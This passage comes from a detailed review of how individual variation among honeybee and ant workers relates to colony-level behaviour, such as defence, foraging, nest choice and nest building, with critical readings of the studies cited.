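The identity of the bee or pair explained five times as much of the variance in stinging as the colony of origin did. However, Kannan and colleagues sampled only bees that were already defensive, which they collected by waving a black ostrich feather in front of each hive and catching those that attacked it. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that colonies matter little. They point out that a wider sample, including young nurse bees, would probably have shown even larger differences between individuals.

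A wider sample might also have shown larger differences between colonies. Suppose 500 bees attack the feather at one hive and only 20 at another. The colonies differ in defence, but 15 attackers from each might behave similarly in the arena, because the sampling method would have removed much of the difference before the test began.

### Pairs of bees sting less than expected

If a bee alone stings in 40% of trials, two bees acting independently would both hold back in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of trials, so at least one would sting in 64%. This holds even if some bees are much more aggressive than others, provided that the pairs are random. For two bees from the same colony, the figure would be slightly lower, because both may come from a gentle colony. It would be about 62% if the colonies' average rates typically differed from the overall average by 15 percentage points.

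Real pairs stung less often than expected. Over the four trials, a pair was not significantly more likely to produce a sting than a single bee, so each bee in a pair stung less often than she would have alone. Kannan and colleagues also compared the real pairs with artificial pairs, made by combining the scores of single bees, and found the same result in the first trial.

Once one bee in a pair had stung, however, the other joined in more often than expected by chance. Stinging releases alarm pheromone, so the first bee was probably recruiting the second. The artificial pheromone also increased stinging in pairs but had no clear effect on single bees. Its effect faded over repeated trials, even though the bees responded to the dummy itself as much as before.

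Colony defence is thus at least partly emergent, meaning that the behaviour of isolated bees does not fully determine it. Someone who tested only single bees would have overestimated how often pairs sting and missed the recruitment.

Earlier experiments also found that bees in larger groups were less likely to start an attack or respond to a given dose of pheromone. A larger colony could still leave more stings in total. For example, 2,000 bees that each have a 6% chance of stinging produce an average of 120 stings, while 1,000 bees with a 10% chance produce 100. The field evidence on colony size is mixed. Kannan and colleagues cite a 1982 test in which larger colonies left fewer stings, but *Seasonal variation in defense behavior in European and scutellata-hybrid honey bees* notes that larger colonies can be more defensive.

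### Do calm companions make a bee calmer?

In a second experiment, Kannan and colleagues tested whether a bee's behaviour depends on the temperament of the bees around her. They put defensive bees from seven colonies into the arena in groups of six for ten minutes and classified those that stung as aggressive and the rest as gentle. They then formed new groups of six aggressive bees, six gentle bees, or three of each, and tested them again.

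The researchers had expected the bees to compensate for one another. In a group of six gentle bees, some might start stinging because no others were defending, while in a group of six aggressive bees, some might stop. But both gentle and aggressive bees were about as likely to sting in mixed groups as in groups of their own type. A bee's classification in the first test predicted her behaviour in the second, but the type of group she was in did not.

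How often a group stung therefore depended on its mix of gentle and aggressive bees. All-gentle groups most often didn't sting, all-aggressive groups usually stung many times, and mixed groups usually stung about three times.

Many bees changed their behaviour between the two tests. Those that started stinging had more stinging companions the second time, and those that stopped had fewer. Kannan and colleagues conclude that recruitment through alarm pheromone explains much of this change. But a strong recruitment effect should have made gentle bees sting more often when they had three aggressive companions, and the experiment found no such difference. Something else could have made all the bees in a group more or less likely to sting, such as how well they had recovered from being chilled on ice before the second test.

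Two older studies had found signs of compensation. In 1951, Lecomte reported that when he removed the most aggressive bees from a cage, the rest became more aggressive. Kannan and colleagues suggest that this was because the group had become smaller. In 2017, Rittschof found that bees from disturbed colonies became more aggressive when the group contained no bees from undisturbed colonies. The intruder in that experiment was an unfamiliar bee rather than a dummy. One defender can drive off a bee, so the others may have more reason to hold back than when the colony faces a bear.

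### Moving bees between colonies

Cross-fostering experiments, in which young bees from one colony join another, can help separate a bee's own tendencies from the influence of her surroundings. Breed and Rogers (1991), in *The Behavioral Genetics of Colony Defense in Honeybees*, chose six pairs of colonies near Boulder, Colorado. In each pair, one colony had responded much more strongly to alarm pheromone than the other. They collected pupae from both, marked the adults as they emerged, returned half to their own colony and put the other half into the paired one. Then they watched the entrances for three hours a day to see which marked bees became guards. The percentages below come from adding up their counts across the six pairs.

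| Origin of the bees | Became guards in a high-defence colony | Became guards in a low-defence colony |
|---|---|---|
| High-defence colonies | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Low-defence colonies | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Bees from high-defence colonies were about twice as likely to become guards as bees from low-defence colonies, wherever they lived. This difference was statistically significant and suggests a genetic cause, although the bees had also spent their larval life in their original colony. Breed and Rogers think larval life is unlikely to explain the difference, because other experiments had found no such effect on similar behaviours.

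The colony the bees lived in as adults had no significant effect on guarding in the main analysis, which treated each colony as one data point. When Breed and Rogers pooled the individual bees, those from both high-defence and low-defence colonies guarded significantly more in low-defence colonies. But that test is valid only if nestmates act independently, and the effect varied between pairs of colonies. Bees from high-defence colonies produced more guards in the low-defence colony in four pairs and fewer in the other two.

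Experiments on stinging have had different results. Ramirez-Moreno and colleagues report that the host colony's genetics affected a bee's stinging more than her own genetics did. Bees moved to a new colony adjust towards its level of aggression, so a bee from a gentle colony stings more in a fierce one.

Guarding and stinging may differ because their stimuli work differently. A worker's response threshold is how strong a stimulus must be before she is likely to take up a task. If a colony has few guards, strange bees get past them and the need for guarding remains, so any newcomer with a low threshold is likely to start guarding. Stinging spreads from bee to bee, so a newcomer to an aggressive colony will encounter more alarm pheromone and have more chances to sting.

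### The colony's genes and the bee's own

According to *A Multiscale Review of Behavioral Variation in Collective Foraging Behavior in Honey Bees* (Lemanski, Cook and colleagues, 2019), a queen mates with up to 20 males, so workers in the same colony often have different fathers. A gene variant may be common among one colony's workers and rare among another's.

Avalos, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic regions influencing aggressive behavior in honey bees are defined by colony allele frequencies*, used this to look for genes that affect aggression. They moved nine Puerto Rican colonies to a common site and simulated an attack on each. From each colony, they collected nine or ten soldiers that stung and nine or ten foragers that kept working, then sequenced the genomes of all 177 bees.

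When the researchers compared soldiers with foragers, they found no gene variant that was significantly associated with attacking. When they compared whole colonies, they found 1,172 places in the genome where the frequency of a variant among a colony's workers was associated with the colony's aggression. The frequencies among foragers predicted aggression about as well as those among soldiers, even though the foragers had taken no part in the attack.

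Nine colonies are very few for a search of about three million variants. Avalos and colleagues found that the frequencies of nearly all the associated variants rose and fell together across the colonies, so they could not tell which variants affected aggression. They think most of the associations are due to chance, and that one or a few genes with large effects are responsible for the differences in aggression. Their best candidate is a region of chromosome 7 close to one that an earlier study of stinging identified in a different population.

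They also estimated heritability, the share of variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. The estimates were 0.31 for individual aggression (95% interval 0.03 to 0.56) and 0.63 for colony aggression (0.50 to 0.75). The colony estimate could be too high because nestmates are closely related and all received the same colony score, so bees with similar genes would tend to have similar scores even if genes had no effect on defence.

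Avalos and colleagues conclude that the group's genetics outweigh the individual's in a bee's decision to sting. The difference between the two searches is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because one compared colonies and the other compared soldiers with foragers from the same colony. If nearly every bee in a fierce colony carried a variant that lowers the threshold for stinging, and hardly any bee in a gentle colony did, the variant would stand out in the first comparison. It would be almost invisible in the second, because soldiers and foragers would both carry it. The comparison between nestmates also had too few bees to detect genes with small effects, as Avalos and colleagues acknowledge.

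### How both sets of findings can be true

Kannan and colleagues found that individual bees differ much more than colonies do. Avalos and colleagues found that a colony's genes predict its aggression better than a bee's genes predict hers. Both findings can be true, mainly because differences between individuals largely cancel out in a large group.

The Konstanz experiment's five-to-one ratio means that if the variance between colonies is 1, the variance between bees is 5. If we test one bee from each colony, colony differences account for 1 / (1 + 5), or 17%, of the variance in the results, ignoring changes from trial to trial. If we average 100 bees from each colony, the variance from individual differences shrinks to 5/100 = 0.05, and colony differences account for 1 / (1 + 0.05), or 95%. We can therefore learn little about a particular bee from its colony's origin, but a lot about an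 attack by hundreds. Averaging may also partly explain why the heritability estimate was higher for colonies, since a measure of many bees is less noisy than a record of whether one bee stung on one occasion.

Living in a fierce colony could also lower every worker's response threshold without making the workers more alike, just as dry air can speed up foraging in every ant colony without changing how the colonies rank. Kannan and colleagues found something similar over a shorter period. Bees were less likely to sting when they had a companion, and paired bees were more likely to sting when exposed to alarm pheromone, but each bee's behavior remained about as consistent as before.

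It is still uncertain how much of the colony effect comes from bees influencing one another. A colony could be aggressive simply because most of its workers have inherited low thresholds. The cross-fostering experiments on stinging suggest that social influence adds to this, because bees changed their behaviour when they were moved to another colony. A more direct test would place bees with known variants of the chromosome 7 region in colonies where those variants are common or rare, and measure how often they sting in each.

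### Breeding gentler bees

Beekeepers can't breed from a gentle worker, so they breed from the queens and males of gentle colonies. This selective breeding gave early evidence that defensiveness is heritable. Beekeepers have difficulty controlling which males become fathers, because a queen mates in flight with many males.

Where Africanized bees are common, a colony's aggression may depend heavily on the workers' fathers. Africanized bees descend from European honeybees and a much more defensive African subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*. *Seasonal variation in defense behavior* notes that colonies are more defensive when Africanized males mate with European queens than when European males mate with Africanized queens. But the effect may not be general. *Examining parent-of-origin effects on transcription and RNA methylation in mediating aggressive behavior* found that workers with Africanized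 fathers were significantly more aggressive than those with European fathers in only two of four colonies.

In *Honey Bee Colonies (Apis mellifera L.) Perform Orientation Defensiveness That Varies among Bred Lines*, Akongte, Park and colleagues (2023) controlled which drones fathered the workers by mating queens from five lines at isolated stations in South Korea. They held a suede target treated with alarm pheromone in front of three colonies from each line. The lines differed in how many stings they left, but disturbance also had a large effect, with colonies leaving an average of about 4 stings when undisturbed and 20 after the experimenters struck the hive. With only three colonies per line, one unusually fierce colony could make its whole line look defensive. The analysis also counted repeated tests of the same colony as independent results.

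The Africanized bees of Puerto Rico are stronger evidence that selection can make a population gentler. Avalos and colleagues date the main genetic change to roughly 1994 to 2006. The bees still have about 50 to 70% *scutellata* ancestry, compared with around 80% in the defensive populations measured in Brazil and Mexico. But in the chromosome 7 region, European variants are unusually common. Avalos and colleagues linked 509 stretches of the genome to colony aggression. In a separate sample of bees, 142 of these stretches also showed signs of recent selection, and the signs were strongest on chromosome 7.

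## How do differences among workers become differences between colonies?

Differences among workers can produce differences between colonies in four ways. Colonies may differ in their average worker, in how widely workers vary around that average, in whether a few workers have a large influence, or in how workers respond to one another. Experiments on ants and bees give some support to each, and several can operate in the same colony. Colonies with identical workers could also differ because of their surroundings, for instance if one has a wider nest entrance.

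Variation among workers is not enough by itself to make colonies different. Suppose that one worker in five is aggressive and that every colony is a random sample of workers. The share of aggressive workers would typically be about 13 percentage points above or below 20% in colonies of 10, but only about 1 point off in colonies of 1,000. Chance could therefore make very small colonies differ noticeably. Large colonies in similar surroundings will differ only if something makes nestmates alike, such as shared genes or upbringing, or if small differences in composition have large effects.

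### The average worker

The simplest possibility is that a colony behaves like the average of its workers. In the Australian ant *Rhytidoponera confusa*, colonies with more highly aggressive workers were more aggressive overall, according to Pinter-Wollman. But these colonies may differ in other ways too, so experimenters also assemble groups from workers they have already tested alone. If only the average matters, a group with equal numbers of two types of worker should behave midway between a group of only one type and a group of only the other. Biologists call this an additive effect. If the workers change one another's behaviour, the mixed group may depart from that midpoint, which biologists call a synergistic effect.

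The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, suits such experiments because it naturally forms small groups. This invasive species spreads when a queen and some workers leave a nest on foot and settle nearby, and as few as ten workers can be enough. Hui and Pinter-Wollman (2014), in *Individual variation in exploratory behaviour improves speed and accuracy of collective nest selection*, put single ants into a maze with eight arms, each leading to a different spice. They classed an ant as exploratory if it entered two or more arms in five minutes. They formed eight groups of ten exploratory ants, eight of ten non-exploratory ants, and eight with five of each. They slowly flooded each group's container and filmed the ants for half an hour on a T-shaped bridge that led to two new containers. One was dark, which ants prefer in a nest, and the other was light.

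The exploratory groups made more visits than the non-exploratory groups and set out at a faster rate. The mixed groups did not differ significantly from the midpoint between the two on either measure. Only the exploratory groups visited the dark container significantly more often than the light one. Hui and Pinter-Wollman conclude that exploratory ants make a group's choice more accurate as well as faster, but the evidence for accuracy is weaker, because the preference for the dark container only just reached significance and a preference is easier to detect in groups that make more visits.

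Neumann and Pinter-Wollman (2019) did a similar experiment on aggression in *Collective responses to heterospecifics emerge from individual differences in aggression*. They put each Argentine ant in a cup for five minutes with a tethered worker of a native species, the odorous house ant, and scored the Argentine ant's behaviour on a scale from touching the other ant to killing it. The scores fell into a low cluster and a high one. In 18 ants tested on four successive days, the repeatability was 0.86, which is exceptionally high. Aggressive ants were not noticeably more exploratory.

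To reach food, groups of ten then had to cross a strip of paper that smelled of the native ants. On average, aggressive groups spent about 9.4 times as long on the strip as low-aggression groups, and mixed groups about 6.4 times as long. The mixed groups' average did not differ significantly from the midpoint between the other two, which was 5.2 times the low-aggression average. In eight more mixed groups, the experimenters painted the ants by type and found that the aggressive ants crossed the strip more often than the low-aggression ones, which suggests that each type largely kept its own habits.

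Both experiments support additive effects, but their test for synergy was weak. The experimenters paired each uniform group of one type with each uniform group of the other, calculated the midpoint of each of the 64 pairs, and ranked each mixed group among these midpoints. They then averaged the eight percentile ranks and treated the result as a P value. This average could fall below 0.05 only if nearly all the mixed groups lay at the same extreme, so the test would have missed a moderate effect of companions. In the exploration experiment, the mixed groups made significantly more visits than the non-exploratory groups but not significantly fewer than the exploratory ones, so their true average may well be above the midpoint.

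The ants in the aggression experiment also came from a single colony, so although the experiment shows that composition can change what a group does, it doesn't show that natural colonies differ in composition. Neumann and Pinter-Wollman cite separate evidence that Argentine ant colonies do differ in how aggressive their workers are.

### The spread around the average

Two colonies can have the same average worker and still respond differently. The response-threshold model shows why. In a common version of it, the probability that a worker responds to a stimulus is:

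P = s² / (s² + θ²)

Here s is the strength of the stimulus, such as the hunger of the larvae, and θ is the worker's response threshold. When the stimulus equals the threshold, P is 0.5.

Suppose every worker in one colony has a threshold of 5, while in another colony half the workers have a threshold of 1 and half have 9. The average is 5 in both. At a stimulus of 2, each worker in the uniform colony responds with probability 4 / (4 + 25) = 0.14. In the varied colony, the low-threshold workers respond with probability 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80 and the high-threshold workers with probability 4 / (4 + 81) = 0.05, for an average of 0.42. If each colony has 100 workers, about 14 would respond in the uniform colony and 42 in the varied one.

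| Stimulus | Share responding when all thresholds are 5 | Share responding when half are 1 and half are 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The varied colony responds much more to a weak stimulus but slightly less to a strong one, because half its workers still tend to hold back. An experimenter would therefore rank the colonies in opposite orders depending on whether the disturbance was mild or severe.

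The exponent of 2 in the formula sets how sharply the response rises around the threshold. With a very large exponent, a worker almost never responds below her threshold and almost always responds above it. Pinter-Wollman gives an example with sharp thresholds like these for harvester ants, whose foragers leave the nest when others return often enough. In one colony, most foragers go out once 0.8 ants return per second. In another, a third go out at 0.4 and the rest at 1.0, so the average threshold is also 0.8. At a return rate of 0.6, the first colony sends out hardly any foragers, while the second sends out a third of them. At 0.9, the first sends out most of its foragers, while the second still sends out a third. More generally, varied thresholds produce a graded response instead of an all-or-nothing one, as *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* explains.

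These examples hold the stimulus fixed, but much of a colony's work reduces the stimulus that prompted it. When foragers bring food, for example, the larvae become less hungry. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor in social insects* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the model in which the stimulus grows at a constant rate and shrinks as workers do the task. The stimulus settles where the work matches the demand. In this model, two colonies with equal needs and equally efficient workers therefore do the same amount of work, whatever their workers' thresholds.

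The thresholds instead determine how strong the stimulus becomes. Suppose feeding the larvae takes 42% of the workers, and treat P as the share working at any moment. A stimulus of 2 is then enough in the varied colony, but it has to rise to about 4.3 in the uniform colony. The larvae in the uniform colony would be hungrier, but someone counting foragers would see no difference. Differences in thresholds should be easier to detect in tests where the workers cannot quickly remove the stimulus.

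There is less direct evidence that the spread matters in real colonies. In 2011, Modlmeier and Foitzik reported that colonies of *Temnothorax longispinosus* were more productive when their workers varied more in aggression, but not when their workers were more aggressive on average. They compared existing colonies, so another factor, such as the quality of the queen, could have influenced both a colony's productivity and its mix of workers. The result also doesn't show which collective behaviour the variation changed. *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers* reports a significant difference in the distribution of thresholds between two ant colonies. This route requires such differences, but two colonies are too few to show how common they are.

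### A few influential workers

A few workers can shape a colony's behaviour if they do most of a task or change what the others do. Pinter-Wollman describes a 2009 experiment in which Paleolog mixed gentle and defensive honeybees. Groups with equal numbers of each were as aggressive as groups of only defensive bees, because the most aggressive bees made most of the attacks. But Kannan and colleagues found that their mixed groups stung an intermediate number of times.

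Paleolog also tested how well groups removed dead brood from the comb. Here the effect was additive, since groups with more hygienic bees removed more. A few bees may be enough to attack an intruder, while clearing many cells requires more workers. Whether a minority has a disproportionate influence may therefore depend on the task, even within a species.

Researchers can also look for influential workers by removing them. Pinter-Wollman reports that in most removal experiments, other workers took over the missing workers' roles within 24 hours, so those roles did not depend on particular individuals for long. Even where a few workers make a colony aggressive, the trait will outlast them only if the colony keeps producing similar workers. A queen's stored sperm could help, because she uses it to produce workers throughout her life. But sperm from each male tends to clump together inside her,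 so the mix of fathers can change over time.

### How workers influence one another

In a honeybee experiment on learning, mixed colonies clearly departed from the midpoint. Cook, Lemanski and colleagues (2020), in *Individual learning phenotypes drive collective behavior*, bred bees for high or low latent inhibition, the tendency to be slow to associate a smell with food after meeting it many times without food. Bees with high latent inhibition learn a new smell faster than a familiar one, while bees with low latent inhibition learn both about equally well.

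The researchers set up four kinds of colony, with six colonies of each kind and about 1,300 bees in each colony. In three kinds, half of the bees were unselected and the other half were all high-inhibition, all low-inhibition or an equal mix of the two. In the fourth, all the bees were unselected. Each colony lived in a flight cage, where the bees learned to visit one feeder on the first day. On each of the next three days, the researchers added a new feeder with a different colour and smell but the same sugar solution.

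High-inhibition colonies preferred the familiar feeder, while low-inhibition colonies visited the familiar and new feeders about equally. Mixed colonies strongly preferred the familiar feeder, as the high-inhibition colonies did, but their total number of visits fell between those of the other two. Mixing workers therefore had an intermediate effect on how much the colonies foraged and a disproportionate effect on where they foraged.

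The mixed colonies preferred the familiar feeder because their low-inhibition bees also favoured it. Living with other bees had probably not changed how these bees learned, since foragers in a separate test kept their line's learning type whether they had spent their adult lives in their original colony or among unselected bees.

The next year, Cook and colleagues watched six new mixed colonies through glass walls to see how the bees influenced one another. A returning forager can recruit nestmates to a feeder by dancing. High-inhibition bees danced less often than low-inhibition bees, but they attracted more followers and turned faster (0.59 turns per second versus 0.52). Low-inhibition bees were the most likely to follow a dance. Cook and colleagues conclude that the high-inhibition bees' vigorous dances drew the others to the familiar feeder.

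Unselected bees danced just as fast, at 0.62 turns per second, but colonies of unselected bees had no clear preference, so vigour cannot be the whole explanation. High-inhibition bees may have had more influence on the choice because they both favoured one feeder and danced vigorously. Testing this would require changing or blocking the dances.

Workers can also influence one another without contact, through the work they leave undone. Ulrich and colleagues tested this in the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, a queenless species whose workers produce genetically near-identical daughters. They made 120 colonies, each with 8 or 16 workers and an equal number of larvae. Some colonies contained one type of ant, and others were an equal mix of two genotypes, two ages or two body types. The researchers photographed the colonies about every 400 seconds to calculate how widely each ant roamed,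 because ants that forage or remove waste roam more than those that nurse the larvae.

If ants differ only in their thresholds, mixing two types should make them behave less alike, because those with lower thresholds do most of the task and leave little for the rest. Only mixing the two body types had this effect. Mixing young and old ants had no detectable effect, and mixing two genotypes made them behave more alike.

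Ulrich and colleagues could explain all three results by assuming that the types differ in efficiency as well as in threshold. Suppose one type can feed the larvae by foraging 20% of the time, while a type that is half as efficient has to forage 40% of the time. In a mixed colony, both face the same hungry larvae, so if their thresholds are equal, both will forage about 27% of the time. The efficient ants work more than they did in their own colony, and the inefficient ants work less, though neither has copied or recruited the other. Differences in threshold make the types forage less alike, while differences in efficiency make them forage more alike, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. This possible explanation is still untested, since the researchers did not measure the ants' thresholds or efficiency.

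### Emergent traits

Honeybee defence is partly an emergent trait because it depends on how the bees interact as well as how each behaves alone. Some emergent traits, such as the cohesion of a flock, have no equivalent in a single animal. Others exist in both individuals and groups, so researchers can measure them in isolated workers and in whole colonies and test whether one measurement predicts the other.

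Doering, Prebus and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Emergent collective behavior evolves more rapidly than individual behavior among acorn ant species*. They studied 22 ant species, 20 of them acorn ants, whose colonies often have fewer than 200 workers. Ants inside a nest tend to be active in bursts separated by quiet intervals. The researchers photographed colonies and isolated workers every 30 seconds for hours. From the images, they calculated the rhythm's period (the typical time from one burst to the next) and its regularity (how strongly the rhythm stands out from other fluctuations).

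The researchers then used the species' family tree to estimate how fast each trait had evolved. The regularity of activity rhythms had evolved significantly faster in colonies than in isolated workers, and the two were uncorrelated across species. The period of the rhythms was also uncorrelated between colonies and workers, but it had not evolved significantly faster in colonies. The evidence that a collective trait can evolve separately from the same trait in individuals therefore comes mainly from regularity.

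The correlation is missing because isolated workers of different species did not differ significantly in regularity, so there was little variation that could have predicted differences between their colonies. This still supports the main conclusion, because the large differences between colonies of different species must then come from something other than the rhythms of isolated workers.

Doering and colleagues think the species differ in how their workers respond to one another. Earlier studies had found that moving ants can rouse resting ones by touching them, and that among groups of up to 15 ants, larger groups are more regular. Doering and colleagues did not measure these responses in each species, so the evidence for their explanation is still indirect. They did rule out the plastic tubes as the reason the isolated ants had behaved differently. They reached the same conclusions when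 they put workers from nine species into miniature nests, alone or with a larva.

This study compares different species. It shows that interactions can produce differences between groups that do not appear in isolated workers, but it does not show that colonies of the same species have lasting differences in rhythm. To test for these, researchers would have to film many colonies of one species repeatedly and isolate workers from each.

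Differences among workers can also disappear at the colony level. Pinter-Wollman describes a 2011 study in which Wray and Seeley watched honeybee swarms choose new nest sites. Swarms differed in how many bees scouted and how many signals they made, but when swarms were tested at the same time, their decision times did not differ significantly. Decision times did vary from trial to trial, and all the swarms took longer in cold weather.

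### How do genetically identical workers come to differ?

Clonal ants can show whether these routes need genetic differences among workers. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* describes an experiment on 36 colonies of four or eight clonal raider ants, all 77 days old and from the same clonal line. Researchers gave each colony a dead ant of another species three times, an hour apart. In a single trial, one ant met the intruder 14 times without stinging it, while another tried to sting in 13 of 18 encounters.

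In groups of eight, the ants' defence scores had a correlation of 0.28 between the first and second trials and 0.46 between the second and third. The differences were therefore real but moderate, and they could reflect a temporary state that lasted through all three trials. They could have begun with small chance differences in temperature or food when the ants were larvae.

Experience may then increase such differences. In some versions of the threshold model, doing a task makes a worker more likely to do it again, so an ant that happens to forage first can become a regular forager. In 2007, Ravary and colleagues reported that individual experience alone could create a lasting division of labour in clonal raider ants. But they did not check that the workers were genetically identical, as *Adaptive phenotypic variation among clonal ant workers* points out.

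Another possibility is that the group itself creates the differences. Maruyama, Crosscombe and colleagues (2026) explore this "community-first" hypothesis, as they call it, in *ϵ-Machine and ϵ-Transducer Analysis of Functional Differentiation in Ant Collectives*. They filmed 50 or 64 workers at a time from three colonies of *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, another clonal ant without queens. They used only ants from inside the nest, because those outside might already have been specialised foragers. Most of the ants gathered in a dense cluster, while a few explored the rest of the arena. Ants kept to one behaviour for several minutes to several hours at a time. The same ants tended to explore repeatedly, but some that were still at first explored later.

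The researchers recorded whether each ant moved from one second to the next and whether its number of close neighbours changed. They pooled these records to build statistical models that predict an ant's next movement. A model based on the ant's own recent movements was right 80.3% of the time. Adding the changes in its neighbours raised this only to 80.4%. A model based on the neighbours alone was right 56.9% of the time.

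The other ants may still have influenced each ant's behaviour. Explorers that ran into the cluster usually stopped, and after that their own stillness was enough to predict that they would stay still. Switches between exploring and clustering were so rare that they hardly affected the average accuracy. In simulations where every ant followed the model that included neighbours, some ants wandered and small groups formed briefly, but no stable cluster appeared. Something the model leaves out, such as chemical signals or a longer memory, must hold the real cluster together.

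Maruyama and colleagues suggest that all the ants share one set of behavioural rules, and that explorers and clustered ants use different parts of it. Their pooled model is consistent with this but cannot establish it, because even if the two types were intrinsically different, pooling their records would still produce a single model, with each type using a different part of it. Some colonies of this species also contain several clonal lines, so workers from the same colony aren't always genetically alike.

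Removing the explorers would be a better test. If some of the clustered ants then began to explore, and went back to the cluster when the explorers were put back, their roles would depend on the group. If none began to explore, the explorers probably differed from the others before the experiment began.

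## Does a colony keep its traits when its surroundings change?

Some colony traits persist when the surroundings change, and others do not. Rock ants that built thick walls in one nest tended to build thick walls in the next, but black harvester ants changed how they responded to food and disturbance after moving. Repeated tests in one place therefore can't show whether a difference that lasts all summer comes from the workers, from something else the colony keeps, such as its queen, or from the nest and the ground around it.

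In her 2012 review, Pinter-Wollman explains how surroundings alone could make a colony appear to have a personality. Two harvester-ant colonies might have identical workers but different nest entrances, one letting out 3 ants at a time and the other 13. The second colony could send out foragers faster every day, so it would score as more active in every trial. A tree that shades one nest could have a similar effect, because ants are less active when they are cool. In both cases the scores could be highly repeatable, but they would reverse if the colonies swapped nests.

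### Harvester ants that move house

The black harvester ant, *Veromessor andrei* (formerly *Messor andrei*), comes close to providing such a swap because its colonies move often, sometimes into nests that other colonies dug. *Variation in nest relocation of harvester ants is affected by population density* (Pinter-Wollman and Brown, 2015) reports that 24 colonies at Jasper Ridge, a Stanford University reserve in California, moved an average of 2.78 times between April and October 2010. In 1994, when colonies there were about four times as crowded, the average was 0.65, so the tendency to move may itself depend on the surroundings.

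Pinter-Wollman, Gordon and Holmes (2012), in *Nest site and weather affect the personality of harvester ant colonies*, measured two colony traits. Responsiveness was the change in the number of active ants after the experimenters put out food or disturbed the colony. Speed was how quickly the ants carried food in and debris away. Colonies differed consistently in both. Those that became more active when they found food also reduced their activity less when disturbed, and those that brought in food quickly also cleared debris quickly.

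A colony's responsiveness was consistent while it stayed at one nest site, but Horna-Lowell and colleagues report that behaviour changed when colonies moved to a new nest. The queen and most of the workers presumably moved too, so the trait can't depend only on which ants are in the colony. Pinter-Wollman and colleagues suggest that the structure of the nest is responsible for the change.

But a colony that moves gets new neighbours and a new patch of food as well as a new nest, and perhaps more or less shade. It is also later in the year, and the colony's behaviour might have changed by then even if it had stayed put. Because colonies choose when to move, hunger or growth could also cause both the move and the change in behaviour.

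### How tunnels could affect foraging

Pinter-Wollman (2015), in *Nest architecture shapes the collective behaviour of harvester ants*, followed 28 colonies of the same species near San Diego for two months to find out which features of a nest matter. About once a week, she put a small cube of apple near each colony's entrance and counted the ants on it every minute for 20 minutes. From these counts she estimated how long it took for half of the eventual number of ants to reach the apple. Recruitment speed was one divided by this time, so a colony that took four minutes had a speed of 0.25 per minute.

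When a colony moved out, she made a plaster cast of the empty nest. She obtained both a cast and recruitment speeds for 32 nests, which 17 colonies had occupied. She then treated each nest as a network of chambers joined by tunnels. She counted how many chambers were connected to the entrance chamber, calculated the average number of connections per chamber, and measured how many alternative routes the nest had. Network researchers call this last measure meshedness:

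meshedness = (tunnels − chambers + 1) / (2 × chambers − 5)

The numerator is the number of loops in the nest, and the denominator is the largest number possible if no tunnels cross. Eight chambers in a chain have seven tunnels and no loops, so their meshedness is 0. Two more tunnels would create two loops and raise the meshedness to 2/11, or 0.18. They would also raise the average number of connections per chamber from 1.75 to 2.25.

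Colonies recruited faster in nests that scored higher on any of the three measures. The volume of the entrance chamber, which limits how many ants can wait there, made no detectable difference.

Pinter-Wollman attributes the result to how ants meet. If more tunnels lead into the entrance chamber, ants from more parts of the nest can reach it and meet the returning foragers that prompt them to go out. Connections elsewhere help news of food spread. In a chain of eight chambers, news from the entrance passes through seven tunnels to reach the last chamber, but if the other seven chambers all open off the entrance chamber, it reaches each through one tunnel. Loops provide another route if a tunnel is blocked. She did not count contacts between ants inside these nests, so this explanation relies on studies of how other harvester ants forage.

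The statistical evidence is also modest. The P values for the three measures were between 0.03 and 0.05, and the measures are not independent, since an extra tunnel can raise all three. Colonies averaged fewer than two nests each, so some of the relationship may come from differences between colonies rather than from the same colony behaving differently in different nests. For example, larger colonies might both recruit faster and occupy better-connected nests. Pinter-Wollman says that establishing the cause would take controlled laboratory experiments.

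A colony can move without changing its nest architecture. Tschinkel (2014), in *Nest Relocation and Excavation in the Florida Harvester Ant, Pogonomyrmex badius*, tracked more than 400 colonies, which moved about once a year on average. These ants dig their new nests, which were very similar to the old ones. If architecture shapes foraging, such colonies should keep their foraging habits after a move better than black harvester ants that take over another colony's nest. Pinter-Wollman also suggests this, but it is still a prediction.

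### Colonies that rebuild the same wall

The rock ant *Temnothorax rugatulus* nests in narrow gaps between rocks and closes them off with a wall of small stones. DiRienzo and Dornhaus gave 18 colonies identical gaps between two glass slides and about four grams of ceramic grit to build with. After 12 days they photographed the nest and moved the colony to an empty gap to build again. Each colony built four nests, two in a covered box and two in an uncovered box. This took about seven weeks in total, not 12 days as Horna-Lowell and colleagues state in their review.

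Repeatability was 0.52 for the area of the wall as seen from above (95% interval 0.24 to 0.74), 0.48 for the amount of grit used and 0.33 for the space inside the nest. It was only 0.15, and not significant, for the length of the wall, perhaps because the size of the gap limited how much the length could vary. Since colonies differed in area but not clearly in length, the lasting difference was mainly in the wall's thickness.

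Colonies did respond to their surroundings. They built walls with about 50% more area in a covered box, where the air was more humid and moved less, and thicker walls when they had more brood. The researchers allowed for these effects when they calculated repeatability.

This is almost the reverse of the harvester-ant result. Every colony had the same gap and grit, so the differences came from something the colonies brought with them. It could have been their genes or their earlier experience, including the effects of where they had lived in the wild. Seven weeks was probably too short to test whether the differences persist when a colony's workers are replaced. Colonies of the related *T. nylanderi* still contained some of their original workers after a year and a half in the laboratory, so most of the ants that built the fourth wall had probably built the first.

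Once a colony builds a wall, the wall becomes part of its surroundings. DiRienzo and Dornhaus suggest that some colonies may rely on thick walls for defence while others rely on workers that fight. A colony might then seem docile because its wall keeps intruders out. They did not test this, but an experimenter could do so by putting colonies that build thick walls behind thin ones, and colonies that build thin walls behind thick ones, and measuring how they respond to an intruder.

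### Food, neighbours and parasites

Food can change a colony's behaviour without changing its workers or its nest. Horna-Lowell and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Argentine ant colonies deprived of sugar became less active and less aggressive than well-fed ones. But the effect of sugar is hard to predict. In another study, Argentine ant colonies were less aggressive when aphids were present, even though aphids supply ants with sugary honeydew. *The Effect of Diet and Opponent Size on Aggressive Interactions* reports that Caribbean crazy ants fought more with fire ants when they had less sugar.

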